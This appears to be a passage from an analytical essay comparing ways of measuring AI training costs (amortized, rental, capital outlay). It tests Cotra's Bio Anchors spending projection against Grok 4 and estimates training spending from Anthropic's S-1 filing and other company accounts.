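The idea of a 1% ceiling is older than Cotra's report. In *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), Ryan Carey split the growth in training computation into cheaper hardware and higher spending, as *Transformative AI and Compute* recounts. He calculated that the trend would reach 1% of American GDP within 3.5 to 10 years. That calculation works with any measure of cost. AI Impacts, the research group that published Carey's analysis, gave its own price estimates in *Current FLOPS prices*. Those estimates use a simple kind of amortized cost, spreading the cost of hardware over three years. The choice of measure matters little when spending grows very fast. If spending doubles every six months, even a 16-fold difference between measures moves the date by only two years.

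Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Cottier, 2023) estimated the cost of final training runs from the price and performance of GPUs. Dividing a GPU's performance by its price gives FLOP per second per dollar. Converting that to FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the GPU stays in use, so the result is an amortized hardware cost. Cottier projected $380 million for the most expensive run of 2025, compared with Cotra's $1 billion. Rental estimates are on average about twice as high as amortized ones, which would put Cottier's figure at around $760 million in rental terms, so the difference in measures may explain much of the gap.

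Cottier also adopted Cotra's ceiling, as a threshold of $233 billion. Combining it with an amortized cost makes the mismatch worse. If the ratio of outlay to amortized cost were the same as in the invented run, a 100-day run with an amortized cost of $233 billion would need a cluster worth almost $4 trillion.

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected predictions from 169 people, about half of them forecasters with strong track records and half experts. Question 46 was about the amount "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" at three dates, the last being the end of 2050. The wording doesn't specify a measure of cost or make clear whether an "experiment" is only the final run.

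The comments Hadshar reproduces suggest that the participants had different ideas of cost in mind. One cited $4.6 million for GPT-3, a widely repeated estimate based on cloud prices. Another wondered whether the size of data centers and a practical limit of a few months per run would cap spending on a single experiment. That comment is easier to understand as being about clusters. Others reasoned from technology companies' budgets and from megaprojects, as Cotra had.

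But the wording can't explain why the participants disagreed with Cotra by so much. The median answer of the forecasters with strong track records was $35 million for 2024, about a 29th of Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. If they meant amortized cost, doubling it to get a rental price gives only $70 million. If they meant the price of a cluster, the disagreement was even larger.

Question 47 has a similar problem with price. It was about the lowest price of one gigaFLOPS (a billion FLOP per second) on a widely used processor. That is the price a hardware buyer pays for speed, whereas Cotra's figure is a price for computation. Hadshar converted the answers to FLOP per dollar and got a median of 7 × 10¹⁷, compared with Cotra's 4 × 10¹⁷. How close the two figures are depends on how many hours of use one expects from the processor. At least one participant thought the main expenses were electricity,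 data center use and researchers' salaries rather than hardware.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) revisits Cotra's forecast, along with a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Alexander describes willingness to spend as money for chips and data centers. Taken literally, that is a capital outlay that includes the building. The invented data center costs $5.5 billion with its building, about nine times the rent for the run. Anyone who put companies' data center spending into Cotra's formula without changing the price per FLOP would therefore overstate how much computation they could afford by a factor of about nine.

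The measure is clearer in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*. The study considers what the American government could achieve by pooling private companies' AI chips and investing on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It bases the hardware budget on the share of GDP that those programs reached in their peak year, which gives up to $244 billion a year. It finds that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electricity.

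This applies the comparison with megaprojects where it fits best, as a limit on purchases. But at the invented run's prices, one year's budget buys only 6.1 million chips, which perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ takes nearly twelve times as much compute. The project would have to make up the difference with chips that companies already own, several years of purchases, better hardware, a longer run or some combination of these. Cotra's ceiling at rental prices and Epoch AI's budget for purchases therefore give similar totals, but for different reasons.

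Some forecasts avoid the question by counting chips instead of dollars. The compute forecast published with *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, projects a leading company's hardware, measured in H100s, and divides it among training, experiments and other uses. Readers need a price per FLOP only if they want to compare the projection with a budget.

A model can also use capital outlay consistently. Epoch AI does this in a projection of how many large AI models developers will release. It defines investment in the largest training run as the cost of acquiring the hardware for its cluster, and has separate inputs for the hardware's speed per dollar and the length of the run. The computation is then:

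**computation = capital outlay × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the run in seconds**

Each $40,000 chip in the invented cluster achieves 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 8.2 × 10⁹ per dollar. Multiplying by $4 billion and by the 8.64 million seconds in 100 days gives 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the correct size of the run. If the developer runs the same cluster for 200 days, the computation doubles but the outlay stays at $4 billion. In Cotra's model, this would count as doubling the willingness to spend.

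## From a company's accounts to the cost of one run

A company's accounts are the best evidence of what it spends on computing, but they divide that spending by period and type of expense, not by training run. The same cluster also appears very differently in the accounts depending on whether the company rents it, buys it, or leases it for most of its life.

### One cluster under four arrangements

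A company that rents chips records the rent as an expense in the period when it uses them. A company that buys chips pays the full price upfront but records the payment as capital spending (capex), which becomes an expense gradually through yearly depreciation.

A long lease falls between renting and buying. Under American accounting rules, a company normally has to put a lease of more than a year on its balance sheet when the lease begins, as a liability equal to the future payments minus the interest in them. Depending on the terms, the company then records either roughly the same expense every year (an operating lease) or depreciation plus interest, with the interest highest at the start (a finance lease).

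Many cloud contracts aren't leases in this sense, because the customer buys a service and the provider chooses which machines supply it. Future payments under such contracts, and under leases that haven't begun, aren't liabilities yet. Companies disclose large payments of this kind as commitments, or promises to spend money later.

For the invented cluster of 100,000 chips, the arrangements produce these figures:

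| Arrangement | Commitment at signing | When the hardware is ready | Expense in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's rent at $2.50 per chip-hour | $2.19 billion | No liability | $2.19 billion |
| Purchase | $4 billion | $4 billion of capital spending | $0.8 billion |
| Five-year operating lease | $5.3 billion | $4 billion liability | $1.06 billion |
| Five-year finance lease | $5.3 billion | $4 billion liability | $1.2 billion |

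The calculation assumes that the chips last five years and are then worth nothing, and that the company leasing them out earns 10% a year. Only the rent includes the cost of electricity, the building and staff.

None of these figures is the cost of the 100-day run. The run's share of the rent is $600 million and its share of the depreciation is $219 million. To calculate either share, an analyst needs to know how long the run lasted and how many chips it used, which accounts don't usually disclose.

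Companies also report the interest on a finance lease separately from their operating expenses. A developer that moved from cloud contracts to finance leases could therefore report a lower computing expense for the same use of the same chips.

### Anthropic's computing expense

The most detailed public figures for a leading AI developer come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document an American company files with the securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and has amended it since. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the same period of 2025.

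Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure exceeded that of the whole first half. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news item, puts it at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares this spending, nearly $40 billion at an annual rate, with $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

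Nearly all of this computing expense is rent. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports capital spending of only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about 5% of the computing expense. Anthropic is one of the world's largest users of AI chips, but its capital spending greatly understates that use because the outlay for the chips is in the accounts of Amazon, Google and other suppliers.

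The expense also covers running Claude for customers and for Anthropic's own use, so it could still be very large in a quarter when the company trained nothing.

The prices Anthropic pays vary too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that computing under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Short-term computing made up about half of Anthropic's computing expense in the third quarter. That expense was 77% higher than in the second quarter, but the amount of computing Anthropic bought probably rose by less.

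If short-term capacity costs twice as much as multi-year capacity, the third quarter's computing would have cost about $7.4 billion at multi-year prices instead of $9.9 billion. If Anthropic also bought no short-term capacity in the second quarter, the increase at constant prices would be about 32%. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show why an analyst can't convert the expense into chip-hours with a single price.

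### What the commitment totals count

Reports on Anthropic's filing and drafts of it put the company's commitments at between $441 billion and about $800 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, combined contracts for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 with further capacity for 2028 to 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave one total for cloud services and a larger one that includes leased chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave only a rounded sum.

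The amendments raised the total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) covers the November 2 version, and its *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) covers the November 10 version.

| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70% of seven contracts, together worth $630 billion, that Anthropic can't cancel |
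| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Future purchases of cloud computing |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026–2027, plus $125–150 billion of later capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and leased chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Computing commitments as a whole |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, including leases that haven't begun |
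| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same, eight days later |

The $750 billion seems to include deals that Anthropic hadn't completed. In *AI*, a newsletter post about a draft of the filing, Parekh (2026) breaks the sum down by supplier. The breakdown includes more than $160 billion for Google's TPU chips through the chip company Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Mowshowitz's figure may come from adding the later capacity to the $630 billion of contracts, which gives $755–780 billion.

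Even the totals in the amendments aren't entirely firm or complete. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls under arrangements that one side can end or that depend on conditions, which leaves about $682 billion. Neither amendment's total includes the additional $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that don't fix a dollar amount.

The dates of the payments matter more than any of these distinctions for working out what Anthropic spends now. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and about half is due after 2030, some of it as late as 2045. The $70.7 billion is less than twice Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026.

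Commitments are so much larger than current spending because developers have to order capacity long before they need it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that the company arranges capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It plans for a low-growth outcome, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Some contracts require payment even for unused capacity. A large commitment is evidence of what Anthropic expects to need, but it covers serving customers as well as training, and the company may never use some of it.

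### Anthropic's own data centers

Anthropic is also starting to equip its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases or buys the equipment. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data center's cost. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects this capacity to replace expensive short-term computing.

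Forlini reports lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years for this program, excluding interest. A five-year lease covers most of a chip's useful life, so the payments without interest should be close to what the equipment cost, or a little below if it still has some value at the end. This is probably the figure in the filing closest to a capital outlay. At the invented cluster's price of $40,000 per chip, it would pay for about 3.1 million chips, far more than the 100,000 the invented run needs.

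The purchase may not appear in the accounts of any well-known company. *Anthropic's S-1 Reconstructed From the Record*, an investors' newsletter from Augment Pulse, describes a loan package of about $36 billion for a company set up solely to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect some of the lenders against a fall in the chips' resale value. The organizers reportedly intend to keep the arrangement off the balance sheet. The loans might stay off it, but once a lease of this length began, Anthropic would normally have to record a liability for its lease payments.

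### Owners of chips, and OpenAI

Unlike Anthropic, the large cloud companies make their outlays public but not what they spend on their own AI models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts their capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion in 2026. Some of this is for capacity that won't be ready until later. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

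If the whole $700 billion bought servers with a useful life of five years, it would add $140 billion a year to depreciation. The real figure is lower because some of the money buys buildings, which last longer. Comparing a cloud company's capital spending with Anthropic's computing expense would mean comparing the purchase of several years' computing with one year's rent. Adding the two would be a worse mistake, because Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents some of them, so the total would count those chips twice.

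Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of an owner's hardware its AI laboratory uses. Alphabet's chips serve its search engine, YouTube and outside cloud customers as well as Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because Google doesn't disclose how it allocates its computing. Anyone estimating DeepMind's training costs from Alphabet's accounts therefore faces uncertainty of a factor of 2.5, even before dividing the total among individual models.

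OpenAI, like Anthropic, rents most of its computing, but the available figure for 2026 is planned spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing this year, while Anthropic recorded $18.8 billion in the first nine months. These figures don't show exactly how much more computing OpenAI uses, because suppliers might deliver late and the companies probably pay different prices. For 2024, Denain and Wu use an estimate of about $5 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute.

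### From R&D compute to final training runs

To get from a company's computing expense to its final training runs, an analyst has to apply two shares:

**spending on final runs = computing expense × R&D share × final runs' share of R&D compute**

The first share excludes inference, and the second excludes experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases. The result still covers every model the company released in the period, so it must be divided once more to get the cost of a single run.

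Epoch AI provides the first share for Anthropic in 2025. It estimates that the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts R&D at 60% of the total. These figures come from projections that The Information reported near the end of the year. Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a gross margin of 40%, in effect treating the entire cost of serving customers as computing. The filing makes the $6.8 billion total plausible. Anthropic spent $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so the estimate implies about $4.5 billion in the second half, and the company spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

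For the second share, Denain and Wu used the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

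For the Chinese companies, the estimates use R&D compute spending from the listing documents. Each period of spending is matched with the models released a quarter later, because a developer pays for training before it releases the result. The FLOP of each model's final run is estimated and priced as rented chip-hours. If a company released both a base model and a further-trained version, the base model's training is counted only once.

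Denain and Wu assumed the price per chip-hour, drawing it 50,000 times from a distribution in which 80% of the values lie between $1.50 and $3.00. The share therefore divides a hypothetical rental cost for part of the work by what the company actually spent. MiniMax's share, estimated at 22.6%, would be around 16% if it actually paid $1.50 per chip-hour and around 32% if it paid $3.00.

Using rental prices is reasonable for these companies because MiniMax relies entirely on cloud services and Z.ai mostly on outside suppliers. But Z.ai's disclosed figure omits the hardware it owns, so its true R&D spending was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. For a company like Google, which records depreciation, an analyst would have to price the final runs at amortized cost too. Dividing a rental price by a total based on depreciation would make the share about twice as large as it should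 be.

MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on one product. Denain and Wu's estimate for Hailuo 02, a video-generating model, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a rough lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

The figures for MiniMax's spending also disagree. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but Epoch AI's table of company expenses gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent nothing on R&D compute in the last quarter of 2024. If the nine-month figure is correct and spending was steady, the twelve-month total would be about $189 million and the share about 17%.

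Estimates of utilization are also weak, especially for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a range of 5–20% for this stage in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Using the geometric midpoint of the lower range instead of the higher one makes the same computation about three times as expensive. The difference matters little for models with a short reinforcement learning stage, but more for recent models that reason at length.

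Multiplying Anthropic's $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025 by the lowest and highest of the three shares gives $390 million and $930 million for all its final runs. If the largest run accounted for half, it cost between $200 million and $460 million in rental terms. The half is a guess, and nobody has measured Anthropic's own share for final runs, so this range indicates only the order of magnitude and isn't an estimate for any particular Claude model.

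At the spending rate of the third quarter of 2026, the same shares would give $2.3–5.4 billion a year for all final runs, which is probably too high. Anthropic's revenue had grown much faster than its computing expense over the previous year, so customers were probably using a larger part of its chips than in 2025. The expensive short-term capacity also raises spending proportionally more than it raises the amount of computing.

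### Experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues seem to disagree with these shares. They put the total computation for developing a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run, so the final run would account for 25–83% of the total, well above the 9.6% at OpenAI.

The two results can be consistent because they count different things. Cottier and colleagues wanted to estimate the development cost of individual models, so they included the experiments and failed attempts that led to each one. Denain and Wu divided by everything a company spends on R&D compute, including basic research, work on future products, and projects that never lead to a release.

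OpenAI's 2024 figures show how both could be true. If its final runs cost $480 million, and developing the released models cost 1.2 to 4 times as much with those runs included, the released models account for $0.6–1.9 billion of its R&D compute. The other $3.1–4.4 billion would have gone to work that wasn't for any released model. At MiniMax, if the factor was 4, released models would account for $127 million of the $141 million spent on R&D compute, which is nearly all of it.

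The shares also differ for two other reasons. First, Denain and Wu measure dollars, while the multiple from Cottier and colleagues applies to computation. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so a final run's share of the FLOP is higher than its share of the spending. Second, the models are from different periods. Cottier and colleagues looked at GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which came out between 2020 and 2023, before developers spent so heavily on reasoning models and synthetic data.

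The better figure depends on the question. A competitor that wants to copy a finished model, and already knows what worked, would spend something closer to the cost of the final run. A company that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for the failures. Denain and Wu suggest that companies further behind would therefore spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

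The price of a final run also excludes staff, the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that staff pay, including equity, made up 29–49% of the cost of developing the four models, with hardware counted at its amortized cost. If renting the same computing costs twice as much, the staff share falls to about 17–32%. If the hardware is counted at its full purchase price, and that is 16 times the amortized cost, as in the invented run, the share is less than 6%. A figure for the staff share therefore means little unless it comes with the measure of hardware cost used.

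Company accounts roughly agree with the rental version. Based on Epoch AI's table, staff account for 25% of combined spending on staff and R&D compute at MiniMax, and 28% at Z.ai. These staff costs include people who don't develop models, such as salespeople. Anthropic's figure would be 41%, but its $2.9 billion for staff includes all other expenses, so the real share was lower.

For the invented run, with an amortized cost of $248 million, development computing would cost $298–992 million. If staff costs are 29–49% of the total, development would cost between $420 million and $1.9 billion. The final run could account for anywhere from about an eighth to more than half of that total, even though both estimates use the same measure of hardware cost.

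### Figures from executives

Executives sometimes say what a model cost to train, usually without explaining what the figure includes. When asked in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. Even $100 million is above the amortized estimate of $40 million and the rental estimate of $78 million, though far below the $800 million outlay. Altman may have included experiments or salaries. He may instead have meant only the final run, in which case the outside estimates could be too low; the range for the amortized estimate extends to $160 million.

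Amodei said in a podcast interview in mid-2024 that current models cost about $100 million to train, and that some then in training cost more like $1 billion. At the invented run's prices, $1 billion could describe training runs of very different sizes:

| If the $1 billion is | Chips in use for 100 days | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware cost | 403,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Cloud rental price | 167,000 | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
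| Capital outlay | 25,000 | 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The capital outlay fits best with what outsiders knew about clusters at the time. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest models of that summer, on about 16,000 H100s. Rents were higher in 2024, but even at $5 per chip-hour, a 100-day run would have needed 83,000 chips to reach a rental price of $1 billion. Grok 4, which came out a year after the interview, had an estimated amortized cost of about half a billion dollars. Amodei might also have meant the whole cost of developing a model, including experiments and staff, or a large run that no outsider knew about.

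In January 2025, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That figure is implausible as a capital outlay, because $30 million would buy only 750 of the invented cluster's chips. In 100 days, those chips would do about a tenth of GPT-4's computation, too little for a model that performed better than GPT-4. As an amortized cost or a rental price, $30 million corresponds to 3.3 × 10²⁵ or 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP respectively, both believable amounts. Amodei's two remarks, made about seven months apart, probably use different measures, so dividing one figure by the other wouldn't give the growth in training costs.

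## Projected and actual spending under each measure

Cotra projected that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The largest known run of that year is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Depending on the measure, it cost less than Cotra projected, about as much, or several times as much.

### Grok 4 at three prices

At the invented run's utilization of one-third, an H100 performs 1.19 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so training Grok 4 would have taken 421 million chip-hours. Those would cost about $430 million at the amortized rate of $1.03 per chip-hour and $1.05 billion at a rental price of $2.50.

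The capital outlay is the price of Colossus, which Pilz and colleagues estimate at $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Epoch AI ranked Colossus as the most expensive AI supercomputer in June 2025, the month before xAI released Grok 4.

Cotra's $1 billion is in 2020 dollars. Prices rose by about 25% between 2020 and 2025, so the projection is $1.25 billion in the money of the time:

| Measure | Grok 4 | Multiple of the projected $1.25 billion |
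|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware cost, with electricity | $430 million | 0.34 |
| Cloud rental price | $1.05 billion | 0.84 |
| Capital outlay | $7 billion | 5.6 |

Cotra priced computation at what it cost to rent, so the projection should be compared with the rental row, which is within 20% of it. Companies would seem to have spent far less than Cotra expected if judged by Epoch AI's usual amortized figures, and far more if judged by the price of Colossus.

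The outlay could reasonably be lower or higher than $7 billion. Epoch AI's guide to data centers reports that Grok 4 was trained on hardware equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, or half of Colossus, which would have cost $3.5 billion. Including construction of the 300-megawatt site, at $10 billion per gigawatt, would add about $3 billion to the full $7 billion. Across this range, the outlay is 2.8 to 8 times the projection.

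Epoch AI's own dollar estimate for Grok 4 starts from a lower figure of 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI based this figure on what is known about the training of Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. At a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the median cost is $490 million. Depreciation plus electricity also comes to $490 million, although rental estimates are usually about twice as high as amortized ones.

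The two figures agree because the assumed rent is low and the depreciation is fast. Excluding about $40 million for electricity, the amortized hardware cost is $1.83 per chip-hour, twice the $0.91 for the invented cluster when it is written off over five years. With Epoch AI's chip-hour figure and the invented run's prices, Grok 4 would cost about $250 million amortized and $620 million rented.

The figures of 246 million chip-hours and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 are hard to reconcile. Together they imply 57% utilization, above the 30–50% typical of large runs. Grok 4's training also included large-scale reinforcement learning, which normally lowers utilization. xAI may have done part of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. If it didn't, the run probably either took more chip-hours or performed less computation.

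The effect of reinforcement learning could be large. Suppose it accounted for a fifth of Grok 4's computation and ran at 10% utilization, while the rest ran at one-third. That fifth would then take 281 million chip-hours, nearly as many as the other four-fifths:

| Assumption | Chip-hours | Amortized, at $1.03 | Rented, at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chip-hours | 246 million | $250 million | $620 million |
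| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all at one-third utilization | 421 million | $430 million | $1.05 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of it at 10% utilization | 618 million | $640 million | $1.54 billion |

The split in the last row is invented but physically possible, since 281 million chip-hours would occupy all of Colossus for a little under two months. Every amortized figure in the table is well below $1.25 billion, while the rental figures fall on both sides of it. The rental comparison therefore supports calling the projection "about right" but doesn't show whether it was slightly too high or too low.

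The comparison is also biased toward understating actual spending, because Cotra's projection was for the most expensive run by anybody, and Grok 4 is only the most expensive one that outsiders know of. A secret run twice the size of Grok 4's would have cost $2.1 billion to rent, well over the projection, but its amortized cost of about $870 million would still have been under it.

### Other projections for the same years

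In 2023, Cottier projected an amortized cost of $380 million for 2025. Grok 4's amortized cost is $430 million at the invented run's rate and $490 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Cottier's and Cotra's projections differ by a factor of 2.6, but both were roughly right in the measure each used. Comparing Cottier's $380 million with Grok 4's rental price of $1.05 billion would make his projection look too low by a factor of nearly three.

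Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did worse, with a median of $35 million for 2024, but how much worse depends on the measure, which the question did not specify. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest known runs of that year, had an amortized cost of $50 million, or 1.4 times the forecast. Meta's roughly 16,000 H100s would have cost about $640 million at the invented cluster's price of $40,000 each, or 18 times the forecast.

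### The comparison in FLOP

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to convert the projection into computation with the forecaster's own price:

**$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP**

Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 25% more. This comparison doesn't depend on a depreciation rate, rental price or cluster size. It doesn't depend on inflation either, because Cotra stated both the budget and the price in 2020 dollars. It is also closer to the forecast's purpose, since the date at which transformative AI becomes affordable depends on computation, and dollars are only an intermediate step in the forecast.

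The result doesn't depend much on the doubtful figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours at one-third utilization, it used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 27% less than the projection, which is unusually close for a forecast that spans many orders of magnitude.

The test can't show whether Cotra got the budget and the price right separately, because a forecast with tenfold errors in opposite directions would also have passed. At a rent of $2.50 and one-third utilization, one 2020 dollar bought about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, around 1.5 times as much as Cotra expected. Spending on the largest known run was 16% lower than expected. Multiplying the two gives the 25% excess in compute.

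At the price in Cotra's 2022 revision, 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, the $1 billion in her original projection would buy 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly eight times as much as Grok 4 used.

### From ratios to years

A factor of 16 sounds like a decisive error, but what it means for a timeline depends on how fast spending grows:

**years = log(ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)**

The base of the logarithm doesn't matter. The ratios below are the average one between rental and amortized estimates (2), and those between outlay and rent (6.7) and between outlay and amortized cost (16) for the invented run:

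| Ratio | Cotra's path before 2025 (4 times a year) | Cotra's path after 2025 (1.41 times) | Cottier and colleagues' trend (2.4 times) | Epoch AI's current rate (3.5 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 years | 2 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 6.7 | 1.4 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

Cotra's projected spending doubles every six months until 2025 and every two years after that. Spending half the 2025 figure therefore matches the projection for six months earlier, while spending twice that figure matches the projection for two years later.

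Cotra's projection is 2.9 times Grok 4's amortized cost, which puts the run about nine months behind the projection. Measured by rental price, the run is less than two months behind. Measured by the outlay for Colossus, it is about five years ahead, because $7 billion is $5.6 billion in 2020 dollars and Cotra didn't expect anyone to spend that much on a run until 2030. In computation, the run is about four months ahead, since Cotra expected affordable FLOP to grow by a factor of nearly 1.9 a year after 2025.

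These are dates for reaching a level of spending. They don't directly predict when advanced AI will arrive, which in Cotra's model also depends on chip prices and algorithms.

At the growth rates companies have sustained, capital outlay reaches a given level about three years before amortized cost does if spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and about two years before if it grows by a factor of 3.5. Slower growth would lengthen that gap, so the choice of measure matters more to someone who expects growth to slow than to someone who expects it to continue at these rates.

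### Runs since Grok 4

With 2026 nearly over, a harder test should be possible, but the data are missing. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, although it estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Growth may have slowed, but more likely developers have done larger runs without publishing enough information to estimate their compute.

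The hardware for a larger run exists. Epoch AI's list of data centers has one used by Anthropic and owned by Amazon, in New Carlisle, Indiana, with computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s and capital costs of $35 billion. If a developer used all of it for one 100-day run at one-third utilization, the run would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra's path gives $1.41 billion for 2026, or about $1.8 billion in today's money, and 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

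| Measure | Hypothetical run at New Carlisle | Multiple of Cotra's figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware cost, with electricity | $1.7 billion | 1.0 |
| Cloud rental price | $4.2 billion | 2.3 |
| Capital outlay, with the building | $35 billion | 19 |
| Computation | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.7 |

No one has reported such a run, and the site may only serve customers. The amortized and rental rows also use the H100 prices from the invented run, and Amazon's own chips may cost less for the same work. Still, the table shows how quickly the measure that matches the projection can change. For 2025, the rental price matched the projection and the amortized cost fell short. For a run like this one, the amortized cost would match exactly, and a critic could use that match to argue that Cotra was right about 2026, even though the rental price and the FLOP would both have been more than twice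 the projected amounts.

### The growth rates in Alexander's review

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares forecast and actual growth in willingness to spend. Cotra forecast growth by a factor of 1.4 a year and Tom Davidson's 2023 model used 1.6, while the actual figure was 1.7. Growth in the length of training runs is listed separately, at a factor of 1.5 a year. Alexander concludes that both forecasters were "pretty close" on spending, ignored the length of runs, and were badly wrong only on algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year when it was 200%. The actual rates come from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model, which used Epoch AI's data.

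The 1.7 almost certainly isn't a rate of spending. Epoch AI has split the growth of training compute since 2018 into three parts:

| Part | Yearly growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in a run | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of a run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |

Multiplied together, they give 3.6, which is also Alexander's figure for the yearly growth in real computation. The 1.7 and 1.5 match the first two rows. So the row that Alexander labels as money for chips and data centers seems to be a count of chips.

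The number of chips can serve as a proxy for spending because the price per chip has been roughly steady. Chips became 1.41 times as fast each year, while computation per dollar improved by a factor of 1.38 in Cottier and colleagues' data, so the price of a chip rose by only about 2% a year. However, the number of chips is a proxy for the price of the cluster, so the 1.7 is an estimate of the growth in capital outlay. It is lower than the 1.9 found by Pilz and colleagues and the 2.5 found by Cottier and colleagues.

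Even the growth rate of capital outlay depends on the starting point. Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with a reported cost of $200 million, was the most expensive system in June 2022 on Epoch AI's list of supercomputers. The record cost grew by a factor of 3.3 a year between Frontier and Colossus, three years later. But in the summer of 2022 OpenAI was training GPT-4 on hardware that Cottier and colleagues valued at $800 million. Starting from that hardware, growth was only a factor of 2.1 a year.

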